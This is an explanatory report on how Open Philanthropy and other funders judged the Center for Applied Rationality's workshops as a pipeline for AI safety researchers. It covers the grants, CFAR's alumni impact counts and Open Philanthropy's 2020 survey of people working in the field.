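# Why funders paid for CFAR as a source of AI safety researchers, and why support fell

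## What CFAR is and how it could supply AI safety researchers

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) is an American nonprofit that teaches reasoning and decision-making, mostly at residential workshops of four or five days. It developed in the San Francisco Bay Area, close to a small community worried about advanced artificial intelligence. From 2016, some funders supported CFAR partly because they hoped it would bring capable people into AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. Their support later shrank, and they explained their later decisions in much less detail than their early ones.

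According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality*, CFAR incorporated in July 2011 as the Feynman Foundation and took its present name in July 2012, so 2012 is the right founding date for CFAR under that name. This history explains why CFAR has given both years. Its *Mission* page says 2012 and names four founders: Anna Salamon, Julia Galef, Valentine Smith and Andrew Critch. Its recent appeal on the funding site Manifund says Salamon cofounded it in 2011. Critch, in *The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR)*, puts the founding "between 2011 and 2012".

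CFAR was connected to AI safety from the start. Salamon had worked since 2008 at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. Its co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, found that people struggled to think clearly about the risks of AI. In 2011 Salamon volunteered to look for a solution, according to a New York Times article quoted by Timelines Wiki.

### The workshops and the programmes around them

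CFAR's main product is an introductory workshop for adults. As CFAR describes the current version, about 25 participants stay from Wednesday evening to Sunday night. They share bedrooms and meals, and spend more than twelve hours a day in classes and conversation, usually in groups of about eight. The price ranges from $1,900 to $4,900 depending on income, with scholarships for some, and includes four coaching calls afterwards. The median participant is 25 years old.

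CFAR's *Sample Schedule* opens with a "bugs list", on which participants write down real problems in their own lives to practise on. Later classes teach one technique each. In goal factoring, participants break a plan into parts and ask what each part is supposed to achieve. In a class on "cruxes", they look for a reason behind one of their beliefs which, if it proved false, would change their minds. In the session on "Hamming questions", named after the mathematician Richard Hamming, they ask what the most important problems in their field are and what stands between them and their goals. None of the listed classes is about AI. If an introductory workshop moves someone towards AI safety, it does so through a session like the one on Hamming questions, or through the people they meet over dinner.

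CFAR ran about sixty events of this kind over a decade, then stopped during the pandemic. It has recently restarted on a smaller budget, with the same format and most of the same classes.

Funders also paid for, or took account of, several more specialised programmes:

- The MIRI Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR and MIRI ran together from 2015, was a retreat of two to three weeks for mathematicians and programmers. As CFAR's *MIRI Summer Fellows Program 2019* sets out, it combined CFAR's classes with an introduction to MIRI's view of AI safety and several days of research alongside MIRI staff.
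- AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) was a series of shorter workshops, which the same two organisations began in February 2018. MIRI's *AI Risk for Computer Scientists* describes a mixture of rationality classes and discussion of AI risk for technically skilled people, with all costs paid, including flights. The last ones took place in late 2019 and early 2020.
- SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a two-week camp in the United States for high school students with exceptional ability in mathematics. CFAR acts as its fiscal sponsor, which means that it receives grants on SPARC's behalf.
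- ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, began in 2016 as an eight-day pilot called EuroSPARC with roughly 20 students. It became a separate organisation in 2019.

Some of these programmes led to AI safety research much more directly than others. A summer fellow spent days on MIRI's open problems and could be working at MIRI within months. SPARC students had not yet started university, and Open Philanthropy acknowledged in *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) that their age made the camp's impact hard to assess.

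### The turn to AI safety in December 2016

In its first years, CFAR presented itself as cause-neutral, meaning that it taught people to think better and let them choose what to think about. That changed with *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (Salamon, 2016), posted on 3 December on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. Salamon wrote that CFAR would now try to improve how people think, alone and together, among the small groups working on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-run future), with priority given to AI safety.

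CFAR made this decision partly because it accepted, broadly following Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, that the invention of general artificial intelligence would matter enormously. It also believed that efforts to make AI safe were "bottlenecked more by our collective epistemology" (how well people form and test beliefs together) than by the number of people who supported them. Salamon argued that making AI safe is a research problem on which nobody yet had opinions worth copying, so CFAR would teach thinking skills and not promote its own views on strategy. She said it hoped to reach AI researchers and graduate students, students in the effective altruism (EA) movement who were choosing careers, and enthusiasts for the study of thinking itself. CFAR suspected that working with these groups would improve humanity's odds of survival the most per dollar spent, but the post gave no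 figures to support this. CFAR would continue its general workshops, partly because it needed the fees.

Several readers who cared about AI safety thought this was a mistake, because a neutral CFAR could attract people who would be put off by an open focus on AI. Salamon answered nine days later in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*. She wrote that CFAR was too small to pursue every good use of rationality training, so it had to choose its work by asking who would help AI safety more if they reasoned better. She said it would still give participants all the information they would want, including information that might lead them away from CFAR's conclusions. She also admitted that she had badly handled the fact that Galef and Smith had joined in 2012 intending to build a cause-neutral organisation.

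One donor commented on the post that he would probably stop giving. He feared that staff who worked and socialised almost entirely with people concerned about AI would come to favour methods of reasoning that led to that concern. He added that progress on AI risk is so hard to measure that CFAR could hardly tell whether its methods worked. Funders have the same problem, because there is no agreed measure of whether their grants improve thinking about AI safety.

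### Who decides at each funder

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was the largest of the three funders discussed in this report. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. A staff member called the grant investigator examines the applicant, Open Philanthropy recommends a grant, and Good Ventures pays it. Nick Beckstead was the main investigator for Open Philanthropy's first general grant to CFAR, in 2016. The published account of that decision is a summary that someone else wrote and CFAR's staff reviewed before publication.

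The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) pools gifts from many donors. It is part of EA Funds, a donation service of the EA movement, and a small group of fund managers recommends where the money should go. One manager usually leads on each applicant, and Oliver Habryka led on CFAR in April 2019.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) calls itself a "virtual fund" because it organises applications and evaluations for donors, who then decide where to give. It began in 2019 with about $2 million originally from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who has remained its main source of money. In each round, a changing group of independent assessors studies the applicants. The assessors and funders estimate the value of each further dollar, and a procedure called the S-process turns their estimates into recommended amounts. The funders' priorities guide the assessors but do not bind them. Critch, one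 of CFAR's founders, set up SFF with Tallinn's support and helped to develop the S-process. Because the assessors change, one cannot tell from this connection alone who judged CFAR in any particular round.

### The pipeline argument

People in these circles use "talent pipeline" to mean the process by which someone hears of a field, gains skills and contacts, and starts working in it. The case for funding CFAR as part of such a pipeline has four steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

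1. The programme reaches able people. A funder can check this from records of who attended. SPARC has an unusually clear measure, since many of its students score near the top in national or international mathematics competitions. Adult workshops have nothing so tidy. When CFAR described its trainees as people in an unusually good position to help the world, a reader of *CFAR's new mission statement (on our website)* asked whether that held in comparison with other people of the same intelligence.
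2. It changes their skills, motives or contacts. Here a funder needs to know what participants were like before and afterwards, and preferably what happened to similar people who stayed away. CFAR reports that past participants, asked on a scale of 1 to 10 whether they were glad they came, answered 9.2 on average. People can be very glad of a week that changed little.
3. Some of them take up AI safety work that they would not otherwise have done. The evidence is a list of plan changes, that is, changes in career plans that people attribute to the programme, together with an estimate of the counterfactual: what they would have done without it. CFAR makes this estimate harder by its choice of participants. CFAR recommends its workshops to people at times of transition, such as those starting or leaving a career, and many of them would have changed course anyway.
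4. The work they take up is valuable. Attendance records and surveys are no help with this. A funder has to judge the research itself, or the organisation that hired the person, and funders who agree on everything else may differ widely at this point.

The steps multiply, so that a programme strong on three of them and worthless on the fourth is worthless as a pipeline.

Suppose that 100 people attend workshops at a total cost of $400,000. Ten of them later work on AI safety, three of them only because they attended. A funder who credits the workshops with all ten would put the cost at $40,000 per worker, but counting only the three whom the workshops added raises it to about $133,000.

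If the counterfactual share falls from 30% of the ten to 15%, the workshops add 1.5 workers on average, at about $267,000 each. If the share stays at 30% but each person's work is worth half as much as the funder supposed, the cost per worker does not change, but the funder pays twice as much for the same amount of good.

| Assumption (invented figures) | Workers added | Cost per added worker | Cost of one worker's value as first estimated |
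|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 3 | $133,000 | $133,000 |
| Counterfactual share halved | 1.5 | $267,000 | $267,000 |
| Value of the work halved | 3 | $133,000 | $267,000 |
| Both halved | 1.5 | $267,000 | $533,000 |

A funder who valued each added worker at $200,000 would get $600,000 of value for $400,000 in the starting case, and take a loss in every other row. The result also depends on very few people. If one of the three would have found the field on their own, the cost rises to $200,000 per added worker.

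The same arithmetic shows why the dispute over cause neutrality mattered. Suppose a workshop openly about AI safety draws people who already lean towards the field, so that 20 of 100 later work in it, but only two because of the workshop. It would have twice as many alumni in the field as the workshop in the previous example, but would have added fewer workers. It could instead add more, if people who already lean towards the field are also the easiest to persuade to join it. The alumni count alone is not enough to tell which is true.

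CFAR says that participants' fees for its introductory workshops cover the workshops themselves and about half of its operating expenses, with donations and grants covering the rest. AIRCS charged participants nothing, so grants or MIRI's and CFAR's own funds covered every place.

### Training people, and recruiting or connecting them

The example counts only recruits, so the workshops get no credit for the seven of its ten AI safety workers who would have entered the field anyway. If the workshops made each of those seven 10% more productive, that would be worth another 0.7 of a worker and would lower the cost per additional worker to about $108,000. Salamon's case in December 2016 rested mainly on this benefit of training, since she held that the field lacked good thinking more than it lacked supporters. Training is much harder to observe than recruitment, because MIRI can count the summer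 fellows it hires, but nobody can easily measure how much a class on cruxes improves a researcher's reasoning.

A workshop can also connect people, even if it teaches little that lasts. It may introduce a programmer to a future employer, or two future founders to each other. CFAR now counts among its early achievements that its workshops helped prompt many people to move to the Bay Area and go into AI safety work. This is a claim about recruiting and connecting people, and CFAR doesn't say how many.

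Open Philanthropy supported SPARC partly because it hoped gifted students would become more aware of effective altruism (EA) and the risks of advanced AI. In 2016, it wrote that its main interest in the adult workshops was that they introduced people to the EA community or strengthened their ties to it. It also wrote that CFAR was particularly interested in the talent pipeline for AI safety.

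## Open Philanthropy's first general grant to CFAR, 2016

In July 2016, five months before Salamon announced CFAR's turn to AI safety, Open Philanthropy awarded CFAR $1,035,000 over two years. It published its fullest explanation of why it supported CFAR with this grant. In it, Open Philanthropy wrote bluntly about CFAR's weaknesses, even though CFAR's staff reviewed the text before publication.

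Open Philanthropy funded CFAR mainly to bring people into contact with the EA community, hoping that some of them would then change their career plans. Success could mean a move into work on global catastrophic risks, a job at an EA organisation, or a career in science or business with a large positive effect. Recruitment for AI safety, CFAR's particular interest, was only part of what Open Philanthropy hoped for. It did not list better reasoning, which CFAR teaches, among its grounds for the grant. The closest it came was crediting CFAR with some success in "attracting and cultivating talented people" for causes the EA community favours, particularly AI risk.

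### Why fund a badly run organisation?

Open Philanthropy wrote that CFAR's management and operations fell below the standard it normally expects of grantees. It thought CFAR had improved little in two years, except perhaps in running the 2015 MIRI Summer Fellows Program. It made the grant anyway because it shared CFAR's goals and believed CFAR had already steered some talented people towards important work. It also thought a lack of money was limiting CFAR, and that CFAR could use a grant to fix its weaknesses.

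That last reason helps explain the decision, because if an organisation is badly run for lack of money, its weakness is a reason to fund it. CFAR was certainly short of money. In its review of 2015, it put its basic operating costs at about $40,000 a month and expected to end the year about $30,000 down. It had recently failed to hire at least three people because it could not pay the salaries they needed. The winter fundraiser then went badly and left it with very small reserves. Open Philanthropy's grant averaged about $517,500 a year, slightly more than CFAR's basic operations had cost in 2015.

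A lack of money may not have been the whole explanation, though, because Open Philanthropy saw less progress at CFAR than CFAR itself did. CFAR described 2015 as a year of great organisational progress, with two new hires, more systematic accounting and separate teams for operations and research. But Open Philanthropy talked to CFAR's staff and to others who knew the organisation, and saw only limited improvement.

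### The budget

CFAR planned to spend the grant as follows:

| Item | First year | Second year | Total | Share (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational improvements | $360,000 | $360,000 | $720,000 | 70% |
| EuroSPARC 2016 | $120,000 | – | $120,000 | 12% |
| Workshop scholarships | $100,000 | – | $100,000 | 10% |
| Half of one staff post | $47,500 | $47,500 | $95,000 | 9% |
| Total | $627,500 | $407,500 | $1,035,000 | |

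The organisational money was for higher salaries, an executive assistant, an operations employee and outside accountants. It would also free senior staff from selling workshop places. The shared staff member would divide their time between CFAR's operations and SPARC's logistics. Open Philanthropy's separate SPARC grant of $304,000, made in May, covered the other half of the cost.

Scholarships, about a tenth of the total, were the only part that paid directly for adults to attend workshops. EuroSPARC cost about $6,000 for each of its roughly 20 students, including instructors' pay and a reserve. The rest of the money could produce AI safety researchers only indirectly, by helping CFAR run its programmes better.

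The grant may have reduced the number of people attending workshops in the short run. According to *Metrics and Milestones*, CFAR's plan for the grant, without the money CFAR would have concentrated on running more workshops, and its executives would have spent much of their time selling places. CFAR had hoped to add about 1,000 alumni in 2016, nearly ten times its previous rate. The grant allowed it to put its accounts, donor records and staff roles in order first.

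### Three success stories

Open Philanthropy gave three examples that it thought plausibly showed CFAR's workshops working as a pipeline: the founding of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), MIRI's hires from the 2015 Summer Fellows Program, and the startup Wave. But it had no comparison group for any of them, and it did not say how many other participants had done nothing comparable.

FLI is a nonprofit that works on existential risk, especially from AI. For this example, Open Philanthropy relied on conversations with CFAR and on comments by Max Tegmark, an FLI founder, who counted four of the five founders as CFAR alumni. The example does well on two of the four pipeline steps, because CFAR had reached able people and Open Philanthropy already valued their later work, having funded FLI in both 2015 and 2016. FLI was also bringing money into the field. MIRI's *2015 in review* (2016) lists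 an FLI grant of $250,000 over three years for MIRI's main research agenda. Tegmark could judge that CFAR had mattered, but nobody could know whether the same people would have founded something similar a year later without CFAR.

The 2015 Summer Fellows Program offers the most direct evidence about AI safety careers, but MIRI's own counts differ. MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016) counts one full-time and two part-time researchers who came from it. In its review of 2015, MIRI instead said the programme and six summer workshops together led to two job offers, to Scott Garrabrant and Mihály Bárász. MIRI already knew Bárász, a former Google engineer who had attended its earliest workshops and worked with it several times, according to its *Final fundraiser day* (2015). He had still not started the job by July 2016.

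That leaves Garrabrant, a mathematician who was finishing a doctorate at UCLA, as the one clear full-time hire. But MIRI had another chance to find Garrabrant, who also took part in the first workshop it held in 2015 and proposed a conjecture there that other researchers went on to study.

It is also unclear what the programme did for the people who attended. Commenting on CFAR's review of 2015, one participant doubted that anyone had gained new skills and thought that new ideas and social connections were enough to explain the hires. Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, replied that he did not claim the programme had developed skill in the median participant, but he thought it had greatly affected a few people and that at least one of the hires "would not have happened otherwise". Soares was in a good position to know, though he was also defending a programme that MIRI had commissioned.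 If he was right about the hire and the participant about the skills, a retreat without CFAR's classes might have recruited just as well.

The programme was cheap if it really added a researcher. CFAR reported that MIRI covered the running costs and paid it $85,000 for developing and teaching the course. But this means the programme already had a funder. MIRI and CFAR ran it again in June 2016, before Open Philanthropy's grant, so its success was weak evidence of what more money for CFAR would add.

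Wave, the last example, lets immigrants send money to relatives in East Africa at low cost. In *Doing good through for-profits*, a profile by the EA careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, co-founder Lincoln Quirk recalled that people at CFAR and in the community around it had encouraged him to pursue entrepreneurship, though he thought he would have done so anyway. He credited CFAR's material with making him far better at it, for instance at choosing what to work on and at listening to what people actually said. Of the three examples, this is the best evidence that CFAR's teaching works. It suited Open Philanthropy's broad interest in people who do a lot of good, but it is not evidence that CFAR led people into AI safety, because Quirk did not credit CFAR with his choice of career and Wave has nothing to do with AI.

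### What a MIRI recruit was worth

When Open Philanthropy decided on the grant, it was unsure how much good an additional MIRI researcher would do, but guessed that it might be a lot. It then finished a separate evaluation of MIRI. By the time it published its reasons for funding CFAR, it had "a substantially lower estimate of the value of this activity", meaning recruitment for MIRI, though it remained quite unsure. Its estimate fell because it now thought less of MIRI's research.

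Open Philanthropy's evaluation of MIRI was far more thorough than anything it described doing for CFAR. For the CFAR grant, it mentioned several conversations with Salamon and other contacts in the EA community. For MIRI, which received half as much money, it had four technical advisers and eight outside academics review recent work, and programme officer Daniel Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research agenda. Open Philanthropy put much more effort into assessing the value of AI safety research than into assessing whether CFAR's programmes led people to take it up.

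The MIRI research that Open Philanthropy reviewed was highly theoretical. Much of it concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too much computation to check. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and, more tentatively, that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might support. Its advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. They compared the output they had seen to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years.

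The review was partly a test of recruitment. To find out whether one more hire would contribute anything valuable, Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour newer staff when choosing five results for review. Garrabrant, the Summer Fellows Program's clearest recruit, was the first author of three of the five. MIRI had not yet written up one of these, an approach to logical uncertainty called "logical induction", and only Dewey and one of the advisers assessed it. The reviewers' general verdict was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive", and the exceptions that Open Philanthropy noted were for other people's papers, so Garrabrant's two finished papers had not persuaded them.

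Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 after considering $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. Since Open Philanthropy declined to pay for those researchers directly, it had little reason to pay CFAR to find them.

Open Philanthropy gave several reasons to doubt the low estimate. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work. Paul Christiano, who had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers, tended to be the most optimistic. MIRI had also predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made progress. Open Philanthropy still thought supporting MIRI would increase the total number of careful safety researchers, generally without drawing them away from places where they could do more good.

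Open Philanthropy's view of MIRI became more favourable the following year. According to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), it gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction. MIRI had not yet written up this result, which was Garrabrant's, at the time of the first evaluation. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical on balance, but it now saw a better case that MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable. The apparent value of a person MIRI recruited in 2015 could therefore fall sharply and then partly recover within about two years, without any new evidence about CFAR's part in the hire.

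### People without machine learning experience

Open Philanthropy also worried that CFAR might mainly bring in people without experience in AI or machine learning. It wanted more people with that experience to work on AI risk, and it was highly uncertain how valuable people without it would be.

The worry had some basis, since both people MIRI made offers to as a result of the 2015 programme and summer workshops were mathematicians by training. Open Philanthropy expected safety research to go best when closely tied to the latest work in machine learning, so in its evaluation of MIRI it saw MIRI's very limited hands-on experience in that field as a problem. CFAR was, however, preparing one relevant project, funded by a grant from FLI, to help promising young AI researchers think about safety.

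### Conditions for renewal

After the first year, Open Philanthropy hoped to see a much better organisation, and alumni doing highly valuable work who gave CFAR some of the credit. It expected to renew the grant if CFAR reached the milestones that CFAR had set for itself:

- publish measures of its impact, especially significant plan changes among alumni;
- improve its accounting and financial reports;
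- send quarterly updates to supporters and quarterly financial reports to its board, and publish annual reviews and plans;
- raise money more effectively, with a better donor database and closer contact with major donors.

An unexpected achievement of great value could also justify renewal.

CFAR gave itself six months for some of this work and a year for the rest. It expected to reach 80% of its milestones with the grant and about 15% without it. This is an unusually clear estimate of the grant's effect, but it concerns office systems and reporting. CFAR offered no similar figure for how many people would change careers.

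Publishing plan changes was the milestone that mattered most for the pipeline, but CFAR's record on measurement was not encouraging. In 2015 it had built a provisional measure of participants' "strategic usefulness" before and after its training, then stopped using it regularly because it was unwieldy and awkward to apply to people. A reader of its annual review found this alarming, and wrote that CFAR might have had good reasons to drop the measure, but an organisation that was failing by its own measure would do the same. CFAR's new promise was only to publish and explain its figures, which it could do even if they were poor. By the time of the 2018 renewal, Open Philanthropy considered the organisational milestones largely met.

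The questions that Open Philanthropy set itself for later came closer to testing the pipeline:

- Had CFAR documented plan changes attributable to it, how many were there, and which were the most significant?
- How impressive were the scholarship holders, and would they have come without the money?
- Did EuroSPARC attract good students, did they enjoy it, and did SPARC's instructors think it had succeeded?
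- Did the Summer Fellows Program and CFAR's other AI work lead to new hires at MIRI?
- Did other groups working on AI risk report new staff or donors whom CFAR had influenced?

Only the scholarship question was directly about what people would have done otherwise, and it covered only workshop attendance. To judge CFAR's effect on careers, Open Philanthropy would have to rely on what alumni and employers attributed to CFAR.

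## Open Philanthropy's renewal and exit, and its survey of people in the field

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy renewed its general support for CFAR with $1,000,000 over two years, almost the same annual rate as before. Nick Beckstead again investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy gave the same main reason for its interest in the workshops as in 2016. According to *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)* (2018), CFAR had largely met its milestones for better management. This time, Open Philanthropy would judge the grant mainly by whether CFAR provided "adequate evidence of its programs resulting in improved career trajectories".

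Open Philanthropy did not say how many careers, or what standard of proof, would be enough. The careers did not have to be in AI safety, because the grant was part of a programme to grow the EA community (Good Ventures, *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2018)*, 2018).

### What CFAR published about its alumni

CFAR had already put out two accounts of its alumni in 2017. In *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk*, CFAR (2017) told the stories of alumni whom it had picked because their work was relevant to existential risk. Several of them guessed what they would have done without CFAR:

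- Patrick LaVictoire, a research fellow at MIRI, thought CFAR had raised the chance of working there from about 30% to about 60%. Since LaVictoire did join, that implies roughly an even chance that it would not have happened otherwise.
- Jessica Taylor, who led MIRI's machine learning agenda, put the chance that she would never have joined without CFAR at somewhere between 10% and 50%.
- Scott Garrabrant, the clearest recruit from the 2015 Summer Fellows Program, thought he would most likely have joined half a year later, though he might have taken an academic post instead. This fits poorly with Nate Soares's belief that at least one of that year's hires would not have happened otherwise.

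By their own estimates, CFAR's influence on LaVictoire and Taylor added the equivalent of between 0.6 and one researcher in total, and its influence on Garrabrant added mostly six months of extra work. A funder who counted every career in which CFAR had played a part would have counted three.

In a rare attempt to quantify the value of training, Soares also estimated that 5–10% of MIRI's research output came from gains in personal effectiveness that its staff had made through CFAR. MIRI had six research fellows at the time, so this would equal the work of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 of a researcher. The estimate was one director's impression, and CFAR had chosen the cases to show its influence.

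CFAR's *2017 Impact Report* covers far more people. CFAR (2017) surveyed all its alumni in May 2016 and sent an updated version of the survey in June 2017. Staff then read each person's answers and judged whether they were on a high-impact path, whether that path was substantially better than their old one, and whether CFAR had played a significant role in the change. CFAR counted anyone who met all three conditions as having an "increase in expected impact". For donors, the bar was giving $5,000 to effective charities that they would not otherwise have given, or planning to give 5% of their income. Of 894 alumni, 159 (about 18%) qualified.

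| Main kind of work | Alumni |
|---|---|
| Donating to EA organisations or causes | 32 |
| Heading for technical AI safety, with no job or track record there yet | 28 |
| Other EA work, or a path towards it | 27 |
| EA or AI organisations other than MIRI and CFAR | 19 |
| Leading local groups or events | 17 |
| MIRI, as staff or collaborators | 15 |
| CFAR, SPARC or ESPR | 13 |
| Other | 8 |
| Total | 159 |

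Few of these people were established AI safety researchers. Apart from the 15 at MIRI, the researchers would mostly be among the 19 at other organisations, which ranged from the charity evaluator GiveWell to DeepMind. A funder would also learn little from the 13 who went to work for CFAR or its sister programmes, because their value depends on how valuable CFAR is.

The total could be too low, since roughly half of the alumni did not answer and CFAR counted about a quarter of those who did as showing no increase because they had given too little information. It could also be too high, since CFAR's own staff made the judgements, working from what alumni said about CFAR. The staff also tried to rate each person's increase from 0.1 to 10, but found that impact seemed to vary by a factor of more than a hundred, so a handful of people could account for most of the value.

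CFAR found that its special AI programmes raised participants' weighted impact about 3.3 times as much as its ordinary workshops. This figure is the average of two estimates, 3.7 when CFAR gave full credit to every programme a person had attended and 2.9 when it credited only the first. CFAR warned that the factors that predicted impact did not necessarily cause it.

In July 2017, CFAR asked 29 of its highest-impact alumni for interviews. It asked what a "counterfactual you" who had never met CFAR would be doing, partly because this made people less likely to credit CFAR out of politeness. Two people did not respond or did not want a profile, and CFAR dropped five more because it seemed to have had little effect on their path. CFAR judged that 13 of the remaining 22 had gained at least as much expected impact as an EA organisation gains from a new hire.

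Twelve of the 22 worked on AI safety. All twelve had known about the subject before they came to CFAR, and it had already been a major focus for eight of them. So in its best cases, CFAR had mostly helped people act on an existing interest. This fits Open Philanthropy's hope of strengthening people's ties to the EA community, but it also makes it more likely that they would have entered the field without CFAR. CFAR kept the profiles private because they contained personal information, and acknowledged that this made its analysis harder for outsiders to check.

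### New figures in December 2019

CFAR had collected all of this before the 2018 renewal, so any new evidence for Open Philanthropy's test had to come from the following two years. CFAR (2019) published its main new figures near the end of that period, in *CFAR: Progress Report & Future Plans*. The report covered 66 technical researchers at MIRI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the safety teams of DeepMind and OpenAI. Of these, 38 had attended a workshop of some kind, and CFAR believed that workshops had played "some non-trivial causal role" in at least 15 of their careers.

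This is better evidence about AI safety than the count of 159, because it starts with people already doing the work. It suggests that CFAR had reached more than half of the researchers in these groups and had influenced nearly a quarter. But it doesn't show that CFAR added 15 researchers. If their stories resemble those of Taylor, LaVictoire and Garrabrant, the number would be much smaller.

CFAR also reported on the AIRCS workshops, which took up about a third of its staff's time. Twelve graduates had taken jobs or internships in technical safety research, six of them at MIRI, and CFAR thought the workshops had contributed meaningfully in nine of the twelve cases. Three had since left, two because their internships had ended. CFAR expected more graduates to enter the field later, since the effects of earlier programmes had often taken a couple of years to appear.

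CFAR wrote that it had limited ability to track its workshops' effects, and that neither it nor participants could say with much confidence what would have happened without them. It also thought it had been "really quite bad" at explaining its goals and strategy, including to funders. It guessed that about half of its impact came from effects other than career changes, such as better reasoning about existential risk, and it had even less evidence for these effects. It promised more detail on its estimates in a document called "2019 Impact Data", which does not appear to be public.

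By the end of 2019, CFAR had good evidence that many people in AI safety had attended its workshops, and plausible evidence that some of them had changed course as a result. It had no comparison group and no estimate of how many workers it had added to the field. CFAR acknowledged that its work had disproportionately benefited MIRI, and that donors who thought little of MIRI's research should lower their estimate of CFAR.

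### The exit grant of February 2020

Open Philanthropy had apparently made its decision before these figures came out. In a *Financial Overview* first posted on 18 December 2019, within days of the progress report, CFAR (2019) wrote that Open Philanthropy had "decided not to continue providing us general support at this time". Open Philanthropy may have seen CFAR's data privately before then.

Open Philanthropy recommended a last grant of $375,000, which Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — General Support (2020)* (2020) dates to February 2020. The investigator was now Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking for the EA community. Open Philanthropy called this an "exit grant" that would give CFAR about one year of operating support. It repeated its earlier reasons for interest in the workshops but did not explain why it was leaving or say whether CFAR had passed the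 test set in 2018.

The reason for the exit is unknown because no explanation from Zabel, Beckstead, Salamon or other CFAR staff has been found. One may still exist, for instance among the answers CFAR gave in a public question session on LessWrong that December.

The "one year" exit grant of $375,000 would cover a little over three months of CFAR's whole budget, since CFAR expected to spend about $115,000 a month in 2020. The grant was three-quarters of what Open Philanthropy had been giving each year, and CFAR called it a "partial" exit grant.

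Losing this support seriously hurt CFAR's finances. Open Philanthropy had been giving about $500,000 a year, while CFAR's income in the first eleven months of 2019 was about $1.5 million. Counting grants it expected to receive, CFAR had enough money for about 12 months but preferred to have enough for 18. It said it was looking for new funders to avoid major cutbacks.

### How Open Philanthropy surveyed the field

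Seven months after the exit grant, Open Philanthropy began collecting its own evidence on the question it had put to CFAR by asking people in careers it valued what had helped them get there. Zabel started planning the project in early 2020 and managed it. Programme associate Eli Rose did most of the work and wrote up the results.

The survey ran from September to November 2020. Open Philanthropy invited 242 people and paid $200 to each of the 217 who answered, which took them about three hours. Most worked, or hoped to work, on what Open Philanthropy saw as priorities for the long-term future, such as AI risk, biosecurity and building the EA community. Open Philanthropy's advisers had recommended most of them as likely to do a great deal of good, with a preference for people who had become known since mid-2017.

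Respondents first described, without any list to guide them, the four things in their lives that had most increased their expected positive impact. They then rated 34 organisations, pieces of writing and places for discussion, including CFAR, and chose the three that had helped them most. From the answers, Open Philanthropy built four measures:

- each influence's share of all the "top four" factors that people had listed;
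- the share of respondents who mentioned it anywhere in their free answers on that subject;
- its share of all "impact points", calculated from the ratings;
- its share of the "top three" choices.

Open Philanthropy gave an influence 1 impact point if it had slightly helped a respondent, 3 if it had helped, and 10 if it had helped a lot. Influences that had hindered a respondent scored −1, −3 or −10 on the same scale. Respondents could give each of the two extreme ratings to at most three influences. If someone chose two ratings for the same influence, Open Philanthropy averaged them.

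Open Philanthropy also calculated a weighted version of each measure. A group of advisers assigned each respondent a weight based on the expected value of their career, so one person with a weight of 100 counted as much as two people with a weight of 50. Open Philanthropy stressed that these weights were guesses. Most were below 100, but a few were much larger.

Suppose three people rate CFAR (the figures are invented). One, with a weight of 20, says CFAR helped a lot. Another, with a weight of 200, says it helped. The third, with a weight of 50, says it both helped and slightly hindered, which averages to 1.

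| Respondent's weight | Rating | Points | Weighted points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Helped a lot | 10 | 200 |
| 200 | Helped | 3 | 600 |
| 50 | Helped, and slightly hindered | 1 | 50 |
| Total | | 14 | 850 |

CFAR's share would be 5% if all influences together received 280 points, and its weighted share would be 2% if they received 42,500 weighted points. Most of CFAR's unweighted points come from the person it helped most, but less than a quarter of its weighted points do, because the advisers expected less from that person's career.

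### Where CFAR came, and how much that tells a funder

CFAR did well in the survey, and Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, put it in a "second tier" with OpenAI and LessWrong. These three matched or exceeded the leading group on some measures of how much they had helped respondents, but did worse on others. The leading group consisted of 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, local and university EA groups, the Future of Humanity Institute, and the works of Nick Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Peter Singer. CFAR's main workshops and the programmes it ran with MIRI both contributed to its ranking.

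CFAR ranked fourth by unweighted share of "top four" factors, though fewer than 16 of the 217 respondents listed it. Answers to the open question varied so much, from medical school to a supportive family, that even the most common ones came from small numbers of people. A few more or fewer mentions could easily have moved CFAR several places.

How Open Philanthropy divided credit also affected CFAR's position. When someone listed AIRCS or the Summer Fellows Program, Open Philanthropy counted it as half a listing for CFAR and half for MIRI, as Salamon had recommended. Nobody measured whether CFAR's teaching or MIRI's research did more to bring those people into the field.

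The results depend on what respondents believed about their own lives, and their answers were not always consistent. Rose looked closely at a sample of 50 respondents and found that about a fifth had named an organisation, work or discussion platform among their top four factors, then ranked a different one above it once they saw the list. Rose suspected that some people, when asked whether an organisation had helped them, answered whether they liked it instead. The choice of respondents may also have been biased, because some of the advisers who recommended them worked at organisations on the list.

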